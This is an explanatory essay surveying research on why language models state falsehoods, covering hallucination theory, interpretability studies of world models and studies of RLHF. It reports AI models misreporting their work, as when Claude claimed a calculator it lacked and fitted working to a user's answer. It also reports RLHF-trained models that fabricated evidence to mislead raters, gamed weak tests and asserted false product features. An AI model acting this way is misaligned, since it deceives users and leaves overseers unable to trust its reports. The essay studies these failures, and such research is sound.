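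A smaller set of 500 questions covers everyday decisions, and each question states the fact that decides the answer. The set is based on a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many language models answer that you should walk because the distance is short, although the car has to be there. Gemini got 3.6% of the 500 questions wrong, GPT-5.2 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%.

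Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to associations that are frequent in the training text and outweigh the wording of the question. They prove a theorem that supports this, but it assumes most of what needs explaining, which is that the wording changes the relative plausibility of the two options either not at all or only within limits. They could not count the associations because the companies' training data is not public. They also checked whether models simply prefer famous people. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of the questions, yet every model made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest. They conclude that the association is with a particular award, institution or field rather than with fame, which may be true but is harder to test.

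TrapQA's questions are traps, so its error rates don't estimate how often these models are wrong in ordinary use. The ranking of the models is also doubtful, since Gemini helped write the scientist questions and GPT helped write the everyday ones. But TrapQA does show that some errors are not due to missing knowledge, because the models sometimes get each fact right on its own and then make a mistake when they have to combine them.

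### Why true text still leads to false answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that removing every false statement from the training text would not be enough to prevent falsehoods. Three of the four authors were at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, was at Georgia Tech. They published a revised version in Nature in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

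Kalai and colleagues show that a model that predicts new text well must make certain errors, even if it was trained only on true text. A model could avoid errors by always answering "I don't know" or by reciting its training text, but then it would not predict new text well, which is what pretraining rewards.

They divide all plausible texts into a set V of |V| valid texts and a set E of |E| errors. The training text comes entirely from V. The model's error rate, *err*, is the probability that a text it generates is in E.

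Next they define a quiz called Is-It-Valid. Half the items are drawn from the same source as the training text, so they are valid, and half are picked at random from E. The task is to say which are which. Any language model can take this quiz without further training, if we count it as answering "valid" whenever it gives an item a probability above 1/|E|. The share of items it gets wrong is *err_iiv*. The main result is

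err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

So a model that cannot tell valid texts from errors will also generate errors, at about twice the rate at which it fails the quiz. The reason is different for the two kinds of mistake it can make:

- **The model accepts an error as valid.** It must then have given that error a probability above 1/|E|. The quiz presents any particular error with a probability of only 1/(2|E|), so the mistake adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.
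- **The model rejects a valid text.** It must have given that text a probability of at most 1/|E|. All the valid texts it rejects can therefore share at most |V|/|E| of its probability. If such texts make up a larger part of real language than that, and the model gives the right total probability to everything it rates low, then the remainder must fall on errors.

Here δ measures calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and how often those texts really occur. A weather forecaster meets a similar standard if the average forecast chance of rain matches the share of days on which it rains. Pretraining tends to make δ small because, if the model gave these texts too much or too little total probability, a simple change, scaling all their probabilities down or up, would lower the cross-entropy loss.

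Suppose a model gets 10% of the quiz wrong when it covers birthdays. Each birthday question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the second term is 2/364, or about 0.5%. If δ is 1%, the model will give a false answer to at least 20 − 0.5 − 1 = 18.5% of the questions.

Birthdays are also their main example of facts with no pattern. They show that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The argument uses an estimate due to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the entries in a butterfly collector's notebook are species recorded only once, the chance that the next butterfly is a new species is about one in five. Similarly, about a fifth of the questions will be about birthdays the model has never seen, if people come up in questions as often as they do in the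 text. The model can only guess these birthdays, and it will be right once in 365 times. It could say "I don't know" instead, but the loss penalises it if it says this more often than the text does.

The 20% figure is approximate because it leaves out some correction terms, which shrink as the training text grows. With 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, these terms lower the guaranteed minimum error rate from 20% to 18%. Kalai and colleagues also show that it is possible for a calibrated model to make barely more errors than this minimum, so the estimate is close to exact in this idealised setting.

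Bender's claim that correct outputs are correct by chance is therefore true of one class of questions. A model that names the right birthday for someone it has never read about is right by luck. The theorem does not imply the same about the capital of France, because the training text repeats that fact constantly, and in practice models rarely get capitals wrong.

### Does predicting one word at a time cause the errors?

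Fitting a model to the distribution of text leads to these errors. Critics often blame them instead on the model producing one word at a time without knowing where the sentence is going. After "Adam Kalai was born on", for instance, the only natural continuation is a date, even if the model doesn't know it. But the proof treats a model as something that assigns probabilities to whole texts, so it would apply equally to a program that produced an entire page at once. Kalai and colleagues remark that people also speak one word at a time. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* had already reached a similar conclusion for arbitrary facts, and found that neither data quality nor the transformer, the network design behind current models, was responsible.

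This confirms critics' claim that pretraining by itself does not aim at truth, even on perfectly true text. But it also means that their phrase "it only predicts the next word" explains the errors poorly.

The theorem doesn't fully explain why language models invent references, one of their best-known failures. Most books and articles appear many times on the internet, in catalogues, CVs and other people's bibliographies, so few references are facts that occur only once. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Their bound sets only a minimum error rate, so it is consistent with extra errors of this kind but doesn't predict them.

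The result also applies only to calibrated models, and an assistant doesn't have to be calibrated. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates. It would combine a list of questions and answers with a calculator and say "I don't know" to everything else. By their theorem, such a system must be badly calibrated as a model of text. This is acceptable in an assistant, because people who ask a question want the answer, not a faithful sample of what somebody might have written. Post-training can move a model in this direction.

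### Exams that reward guessing

Post-training reduces some falsehoods, including the common misconceptions that TruthfulQA tested. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the rest persist because developers judge models mostly by tests that give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". On such a test, a student who is unsure should always guess, because guessing is the only way to earn a point.

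"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but under its marking guide "I don't know" might still score lower than an answer rated fair despite containing a falsehood.

Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to tell the model so in the question. If the instructions say to answer only when more than a fraction t confident, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t). Someone who is right with probability c then scores, on average,

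c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. At t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points. A guess held with 60% confidence scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so "I don't know", at 0, is better. At t = 0.5, an error costs only 1 point, and the same guess scores +0.2 and is worth making. (The 2025 version misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2, which the Nature version corrects.)

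To see whether scoring can discourage a known improvement, Kalai and colleagues ran four leading models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They then added a simple precaution, having the model answer each question twice and decline if the answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers for every model, but it also reduced correct ones, so all four scored lower on accuracy. When they included the scoring rule in the question, the precaution raised every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers they tried. With no penalty, the model used its second answer to choose the better of the two instead of declining.

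The experiment shows that accuracy scores make this precaution look bad, but showing that they are why assistants still guess would require evidence about how companies choose between versions of their models. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that the remedy has a practical weakness, because people rarely tell a chatbot how confident they want it to be. An assistant would have to judge for itself that a mistake about a lift's weight limit is worse than one about an acronym.

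Stating the stakes did not make the models cautious enough either. When the instructions implied a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four models scored below zero without the precaution, so they would have scored higher by never answering. They may misjudge how likely they are to be right, or they may judge it well but fail to act on it. Studies of what models represent internally could help distinguish between these explanations.

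### How often are current models wrong?

We can work out how often each model was wrong from its SimpleQA scores. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, the score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, so subtracting it from the accuracy gives the error rate. The models ran at their default settings, and the figures may be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

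| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct, with precaution | Wrong, with precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

These were leading models in late 2025, and a wrong answer rate of 28% to 47% is high. But the questions concern obscure facts, such as the years in which Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice-president of Mexico, so the rates are a poor guide to errors on everyday requests. The ranking also depends on how answers are scored. Claude Opus 4.5 comes last on accuracy but second when each error loses a point, because it declined a third of the questions. Similarly, of two older OpenAI models, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered nearly everything and got more than three quarters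 wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined.

Web search gives a model something to rely on besides its memory. For TrapQA, Hu and colleagues also ran the scientist questions with profiles of both candidates in the prompt, and the results indicate how much search could help. DeepSeek's error rate without reasoning fell from 37.23% to 3.38%, and Claude's with less reasoning fell from 23.90% to 0.17%. There were no errors in the other six combinations of model and setting. Providing the profiles removed nearly all the errors on these questions, although Bender had said that looking up documents first would not help.

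This is the best case for search, though, because the researchers supplied the right documents. A real search may find nothing useful or something false, and training a model to do well on ordinary tests would still encourage it to guess in those cases. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 work for general readers, adds that some questions have no available answer, however large the model or good the search. The only reliable response to those questions is to say that no answer is available.

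A model's own uncertainty may not be enough to tell it when to do that. Hu and colleagues tested several methods for detecting errors in the answers that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave to the scientist questions. They measured how often each method rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a correct one; guessing would score 50%. Methods based on signs of uncertainty, such as disagreement between repeated answers, scored between 53% and 58%, because the model was often confidently wrong. A method that compared the answer with the profiles of both scientists scored 99%.

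## Do models represent the things that text describes?

In *Climbing Towards NLU* (2020; "NLU" is natural language understanding), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. The dispute began with a blog post and a long Twitter discussion in 2018, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*, another blog post about it.

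Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers want to get across. They define understanding as recovering the intent behind an expression. Intents concern things outside language, such as the window someone asks you to open. Training text contains only expressions, so Bender and Koller argue that a learner with nothing else cannot work out the intents behind them.

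In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus can reply with vague praise, because A will read a meaning into it. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to use them as a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus cannot help, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

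Bender and Koller also tried the bear message on GPT-2, which gave useless replies, and asked it to complete "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they wrote that this problem was beyond any pure language model. They were wrong, because GPT-3, released the same year with no post-training, added two-digit numbers correctly almost every time after a few worked examples. The bear example is less clear. Current assistants give sensible advice about bears, but they were trained on a great deal of text about them, while the octopus had read only two people's messages.

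The main argument on the other side is that text is easier to predict with a model of whatever produced it. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the example of a detective novel that ends with the detective about to name the culprit. Following the plot helps to predict the name. The same applies to a list of chess moves. A program can predict opening moves by counting which moves usually follow others, but most games soon reach positions that have never occurred before. A program that keeps track of the pieces can still rule out illegal moves, so its loss will be lower. Pretraining therefore rewards keeping track of the pieces, even if their positions are never given in the text.

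This shows that pretraining rewards such a representation, usually called a world model, but not that pretraining produces one. A collection of shortcuts might predict text nearly as well and be easier to learn.

Both sides expect models to produce fluent text that is often correct, so more examples of it won't show which side is right. If a model represents the things that text describes, some part of its internal state should vary with those things, and altering that part should change the output as changing the things would. That part should also help the model with new tasks about the same things. Bender and Koller could accept that a model meets all three conditions and still deny that it understands, because their definition of understanding requires working out what a speaker intends. But they also predicted that a system without access to the world would fail in new situations, and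 a system with a good world model would have a way to succeed in them.

### How researchers look inside a model

At each layer, a language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations. To *probe* a model, researchers pick a property y, such as whether a square on a board is occupied, and record the activations h for many inputs. They then fit a linear probe by finding the weights w that minimise the sum of (w·h − y)² over those inputs. They often measure how well the probe predicts y on new inputs with R², which is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average.

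A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Similarly, you can tell roughly how fast a car is going from the noise of its engine, but muffling the engine won't slow the car down. Researchers therefore also intervene. They change the activations partway through the calculation and observe what happens to the output.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic combined the two approaches to trace chains of steps, or circuits, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the company released in October 2024. Single neurons typically respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement for parts of the network, made of 30 million "features". Each feature is active only occasionally, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or words that rhyme with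 "it". For a given prompt, the researchers mapped which features contributed to which others and to the output. Because this map describes the replacement, they then suppressed or boosted the same features in Claude itself to check that the output changed as the map predicted.

The researchers got satisfying insight from the method for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The method also doesn't explain how the model moves information from one token to another, which is sometimes the most important step. The published cases show that certain mechanisms exist in Claude, but not how common those mechanisms are.

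### Board positions and true statements

In the best-known early test, in 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games of Othello, in which players place discs on a board and flip their opponent's. The network received each game only as a list of moves, without the board or the rules. After training, about 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal moves. It hadn't memorised the games, because it did almost as well on games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves when the researchers left all of those games out of its training.

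Probes could read the state of each square from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26% for an untrained network. These probes were small neural networks, and linear probes did badly. But in 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes worked well when trained to classify discs as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white. Li and colleagues also altered the activations to flip a disc in the network's representation of the board, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for positions that no real game could reach, so the network was using its representation of the board to choose moves.

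Later work questioned how fully such a network represents the board. Researchers who examined one in 2024 concluded that it relied on a "bag of heuristics", meaning many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board. A set of such rules can still compute the position, so this finding does not by itself refute Li and colleagues.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks trained on Othello moves use the board when they learn something new. They gave each board position an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, trained a network further on 100 labelled examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different sequences of moves that lead to the same position. On a scale from 0 for uninformative to 1 for perfect, a transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70, and one with no Othello training scored 0.71. The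 trained transformer was also worse at telling different positions apart, especially those with the same legal moves. When the researchers trained another kind of network to reconstruct the board, it often got discs wrong but still produced a position with the right legal moves.

But learning to predict moves helped a great deal on another test by Vafa and colleagues, in which networks had to learn to identify which colour had more discs on the board. The answer depends on the position and not just on the legal moves. The transformer already trained on Othello reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the one without that training. Othello networks seem to represent the discs, but most accurately where the next move depends on them, and they don't seem to rely on the position automatically in a new task.

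Researchers have also looked for a representation of truth itself. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark gave models from Meta's LLaMA family simple statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They found a direction in the space of activations that separated true statements from false ones, and a direction fitted to statements about one subject often worked for other subjects. Shifting the activations along such a direction made the models treat false statements as true, or true ones as false.

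Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the direction they had found tracked truth or only how probable the text was. Among simple statements, the true ones are usually more probable, but among negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in France", the false ones tended to be more probable. A probe trained to detect probable text did poorly at detecting truth.

However, the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found in 2023 that earlier probes of this kind, when trained on ordinary statements, often did no better than chance on negated ones. These probes may have picked up some other property that usually accompanies truth, such as being the kind of thing people say. Marks and Tegmark got better results by training on statements together with their negations, but with more complicated statements, a probe could still pick up other properties instead of truth. Even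 if a model separates true from false statements when it reads them, it may still write false ones.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravitation

Johannes Kepler found that the planets move in ellipses, which let him predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applies to tides and falling apples. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

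They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, about the size of a small GPT-2, to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions were extremely accurate, with an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. It predicted the forces at the other points poorly.

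In a larger test on thousands of systems, the researchers searched for the formula that best described the forces the network predicted. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers ran the same search on a simple program that had the true masses, positions and velocities, it returned Newton's law every time.

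That program had an advantage over the network, which could not have worked out a planet's mass from the positions because that mass has almost no effect on the planet's orbit. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true forces from each test system in the training data, so the network only had to account for distance. In the test on our solar system, they scaled the forces so that mass made no difference. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass and got another nonsensical law. So missing information about mass probably doesn't explain the failure.

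They ran a smaller test on three commercial models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of those times, and had to give the force at the rest. Most of the results were poor. All three could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, but the prompt called the numbers "outcomes" and did not mention force, so the models had to recognise that the law applied.

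Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied to this work in *From Kepler to Newton*, blaming the way the network received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each a separate token. Neighbouring intervals started out as unrelated as two random words, and the network only partly learned which ones were close together. When Liu and colleagues probed the original network for its map of space, they got an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Without accurate distances, the network could not compute gravity.

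They therefore trained new transformers on the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They added a little random noise to the positions during training, so that the networks learned to correct small errors instead of letting them build up until the planet fell into the sun or flew off. What these networks represented depended on how many past positions they could use:

| Past positions available | R² for the forces | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
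|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The mathematics of motion explains the first row. For a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)·Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's path in a straight line. The last one bends it towards the sun. Here *a* is the acceleration, the force divided by the planet's mass. To predict well, a network with only two positions has to compute something like *a*. A network with a hundred positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it, as Kepler did.

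The Keplerian networks also made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. This complicates the argument that good prediction requires a model of what produced the data. The networks learned something true about orbits, so it would be misleading to say that their predictions only looked right. But training favoured the description most useful for prediction over the one that explains the motion, and giving the networks more information moved them further from Newton's laws.

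Liu and colleagues used a simpler simulation in which every star had the same mass, and they relied on linear probes. They did not show that their Newtonian network could use the law in a new task, which the original network had failed to do. They suggest that it would handle unfamiliar situations better, but call this speculation.

### Facts, sums and line breaks in Claude

Language models learn from text on so many subjects that no single law describes what they should have learned. Lindsey and colleagues instead traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at particular answers. When it completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. Replacing the Texas features with those for California changed the answer to "Sacramento", which is evidence that the model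 was not just reciting a memorised phrase. A more direct route from Dallas to Austin operated alongside this reasoning.

Claude adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimates the size of the answer, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "near 92". The other finds the last digit from a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5, so Claude does compute the sum, though by a method that schools don't teach.

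The entry for 6 and 9 in this table is also active in text that doesn't ask for a sum. In one case, Claude was predicting the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal has published one volume a year since 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped the entry for the one that adds 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Claude had picked up a regularity in how journals number their volumes and was using arithmetic to apply it, which is a small but clear example of predicting text by modelling what produced it.

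Bender and Koller might reply that years and volume numbers are only more text, and that Claude has learned relations between strings. But these strings are related because of how publishers number volumes, and Claude uses that relation to work out an answer instead of recalling a phrase.

The layout of text on a page is even further removed from the meaning of its words. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width, such as old printed documents. A person can see the right-hand margin, but Claude receives only tokens, without their lengths, so it must have learned how many characters each one contains. It must then add up the characters since the last line break, infer the width from earlier lines, and work out whether the next word will fit.

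Gurnee and colleagues found features that are each active over a certain range of character counts, much as "place cells" in an animal's brain fire when the animal is in a certain place. Together, these features represent the counts along a curve in the space of activations. Attention heads, the parts of the network that compare tokens, then "twist" this curve to compare the current count with the line width, which gives the space remaining. Interventions confirmed that Claude uses these representations. The researchers also found strings of characters that disrupted the count, and they likened these strings to visual illusions.

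A follow-up, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the same mechanism in models with public parameters. It also found features that represent position in a line, but a model's size alone did not determine how well it predicted line breaks. The automatically generated descriptions of these features often missed their role in counting, so any account of a model that relies on feature labels warrants caution. This includes the accounts of the Dallas and addition examples, although researchers also tested those features by intervening.

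### Explaining a concept and using it

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it said that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This correctly describes the school method, but Claude had used a different one. They point out that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while its own method of adding comes from a separate process of adjustment. Nothing in pretraining ensures that the explanation matches the method.

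*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite mismatch, in which a model explains a concept correctly but fails to apply it. In one example, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. When asked to fill in a missing word in such a poem, it chose one that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that its choice didn't rhyme.

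Mancoridis and colleagues use exams to explain why this is surprising. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so an examiner can test them with a small set of questions, called a keystone. Any person who answers the whole keystone correctly will also judge every other example or definition of the concept correctly. A person who can define a haiku well, for example, usually understands what one is. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the keystone correctly but still misjudges other examples or definitions. The name comes from the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

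"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example of it, and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. When asked whether something was an example, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time, which the paper reports as 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at producing examples, failing 23% of the time, and Qwen2-VL was the worst, failing 62% of the time.

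These results show that a language model's correct definition of a concept is weak evidence that the model can apply it. It is less clear how much models differ from people in this respect. Mancoridis and colleagues claim that people would not make such errors, but they support the claim with selected examples and did not report how people scored on the same tasks. Many students can define the sunk cost fallacy and still fail to spot it in a Reddit post, which was one of the models' tasks.

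In another test, the models produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, had to classify it as one or the other. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, did so in about 2%. Despite this consistency, DeepSeek-R1 still failed 39% of the tasks that involved producing an example. All these models are now old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current ones. But newer models failed in a similar way on TrapQA's questions from 2026, stating facts correctly but not applying them.

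### When a model recognises a name but lacks the answer

In the errors described so far, the model has the information but fails to use it. A model can also answer when it lacks the information. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without conversation formatting, and it continued with "pickleball". When they asked for the same information in a user's question, Claude replied that it had no record of such a person.

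They traced this refusal to a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when Claude is answering a user. A familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan's, activates "known entity" features, which suppress the refusal and allow an answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known entity" features for Batkin, Claude named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. They expected that activating the features for unknown names would make Claude refuse the question about Jordan, but it did not. Many of the effects also required unnaturally strong changes, so the researchers have probably found only part of the mechanism.

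This mechanism responds to whether a name is familiar, not whether the model knows the answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the "known entity" features. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. Claude also declined, without any intervention, when asked about Josh Batson, one of the researchers, who is less well known.

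The case helps to explain why models invent references, which the theorem of Kalai and colleagues did not fully account for. A model is most likely to invent references to work by people whose names it recognises but whose writing it has not retained. The case also gives one reason why a model might misjudge how likely it is to be right. However, it comes from one small model, and others may work differently.

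Two calculations by Claude show the clearest contrast between working out an answer and making one up. One problem required the square root of 0.64, and Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude got this from the square root of 64. Another required the cosine of 23,423, which Claude cannot compute directly. It gave a number and claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none. The researchers found no sign of a calculation in their map of its steps, but the map is incomplete, so they couldn't rule one out. Claude may at least have favoured digits that are common among cosines.

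The researchers then asked for the cosine as a step in a longer problem and told Claude that the user had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5. Claude divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. This is close to the true value, which is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians, but Claude derived it from the user's answer instead of the angle. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude changed its working to fit. When they repeated the test with the square root of 64, Claude still got 8 every time.

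Whether Claude's answers only look right depends on the task. The same model computed the square root but made up the cosine, and it presented both as orderly steps in equally fluent prose. A reader could not have told from the text which answer depended on the mathematics, but changing the suggested answer and asking again revealed the difference.

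## Does training on people's approval make answers truer or only more convincing?

A person rating Claude's two calculations might well have given the square root and the made-up cosine the same score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people would rate highly, rather than likely text, usually by using a reward model that predicts the ratings. Truth is part of the target only when raters can tell whether an answer is correct, and otherwise RLHF rewards answers for looking right.

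### When inventing an answer beats admitting ignorance

Suppose a rater gives an answer 1 point if she finds no error in it and 0 if she finds one, and gives 0.3 to "I don't know", which is honest but not very helpful. She catches a share d of wrong answers. When the model can't answer correctly, a made-up answer gets 1 − d points on average, which is more than 0.3 whenever d is below 0.7. So even a rater who catches 60% of wrong answers trains the model to make answers up, because they get 0.4 points on average.

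She could punish errors more heavily by deducting k points for each one she catches. An invented answer would then earn (1 − d) − dk points on average. At d = 0.6, a penalty of 1 point is enough to make "I don't know" the better choice. At d = 0.1, the penalty would have to exceed 6 points, and no penalty discourages errors she never catches.

Training also affects which errors the model makes. Suppose a rater catches obvious slips nine times in ten and subtle ones twice in ten. If an answer earns 1 when she approves it and 0 when she doesn't, wrong answers with an obvious slip average 0.1 and those with a subtle slip average 0.8. Training therefore favours subtle slips, and she will catch a smaller share of errors as it goes on, even if she works just as hard.

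A correct answer earns the full point in this example, so a model that can find the truth does best by stating it. But real raters sometimes reject correct answers. If the rater rejects a correct but surprising answer 30% of the time, that answer earns 0.7 points on average, less than the subtle error earns.

### Do people accept more wrong answers after RLHF?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people accepted models' wrong answers before and after training on people's approval. The study used two small open models with about 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

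For the story questions, they tried two reward models, one trained to imitate people's judgements of such arguments and one trained on general chat preferences. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This roughly matched how their raters checked code.

They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the story, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct judgements. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs and how much their overall approval rose.

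| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF | Rise in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

RLHF barely improved the models' correctness. With the task-specific reward model, the readers misjudged 58.5% of the answers after RLHF, more than the 50% expected from random guessing. They used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, so they hadn't become lazier. The trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and no longer argued for one option and then the other. The programs became harder to read, and some passed every test that a student wrote but failed most of the full set.

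These results match the rater example closely, but the experiment had a serious weakness. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut each story to about 480 tokens, although the stories averaged about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The model being trained therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward models couldn't have recognised it because they received no story at all.

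Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the full stories, the general reward model and a newer Llama model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, whereas in their rerun of the original set-up it fell as the reward rose. They blame the missing text for the original result, but this difference suggests that the older model or its way of answering also mattered. They ran no tests with human raters, so the remaining wrong answers may still have become more convincing.

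Wen's team replied to the critique alongside another version of it, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They say that they withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long source, and that companies with less computing power often shorten texts too. Such a set-up is reasonable to study, but the 2024 paper mentioned neither feature and presented its set-up as standard practice.

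The story experiments are therefore good evidence about what RLHF does when neither the model nor the reward model has the facts, but not about RLHF in general. The programming result is less vulnerable to this criticism. The code also shortened about a third of the programming problems, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect.

### Claims that the model has reason to think false

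An assistant can also mislead people when it has the facts. The 2025 paper *Machine Bullshit* describes a simulated shop where a customer asks for a product with a certain feature. The customer can see only the price, while the assistant has a table of the products' features. The researchers compared small Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

When the table showed that the cheapest product lacked the feature, Llama-3-8b still claimed that the product had it 11.8% of the time before RLHF and 67.9% of the time afterwards. When the table left this open, the rate of such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. When the product did have the feature, the rate rose from 87.5% to 97.8%. The three situations were equally common in the test, so the share of the model's positive claims that the table supported fell from 73% to 39%.

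To find out whether the model had lost track of the facts, the researchers asked it separate multiple-choice questions and treated the probability p that it gave to a statement as its belief. With y equal to 1 when the assistant claimed the statement was true and 0 when it claimed it was false, the Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where r is the correlation between the two. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers conclude that the model still represented the facts about as well as before but had become less committed to reporting them. The result depends on whether those probabilities deserve to be called beliefs, but the change in its claims about products doesn't.

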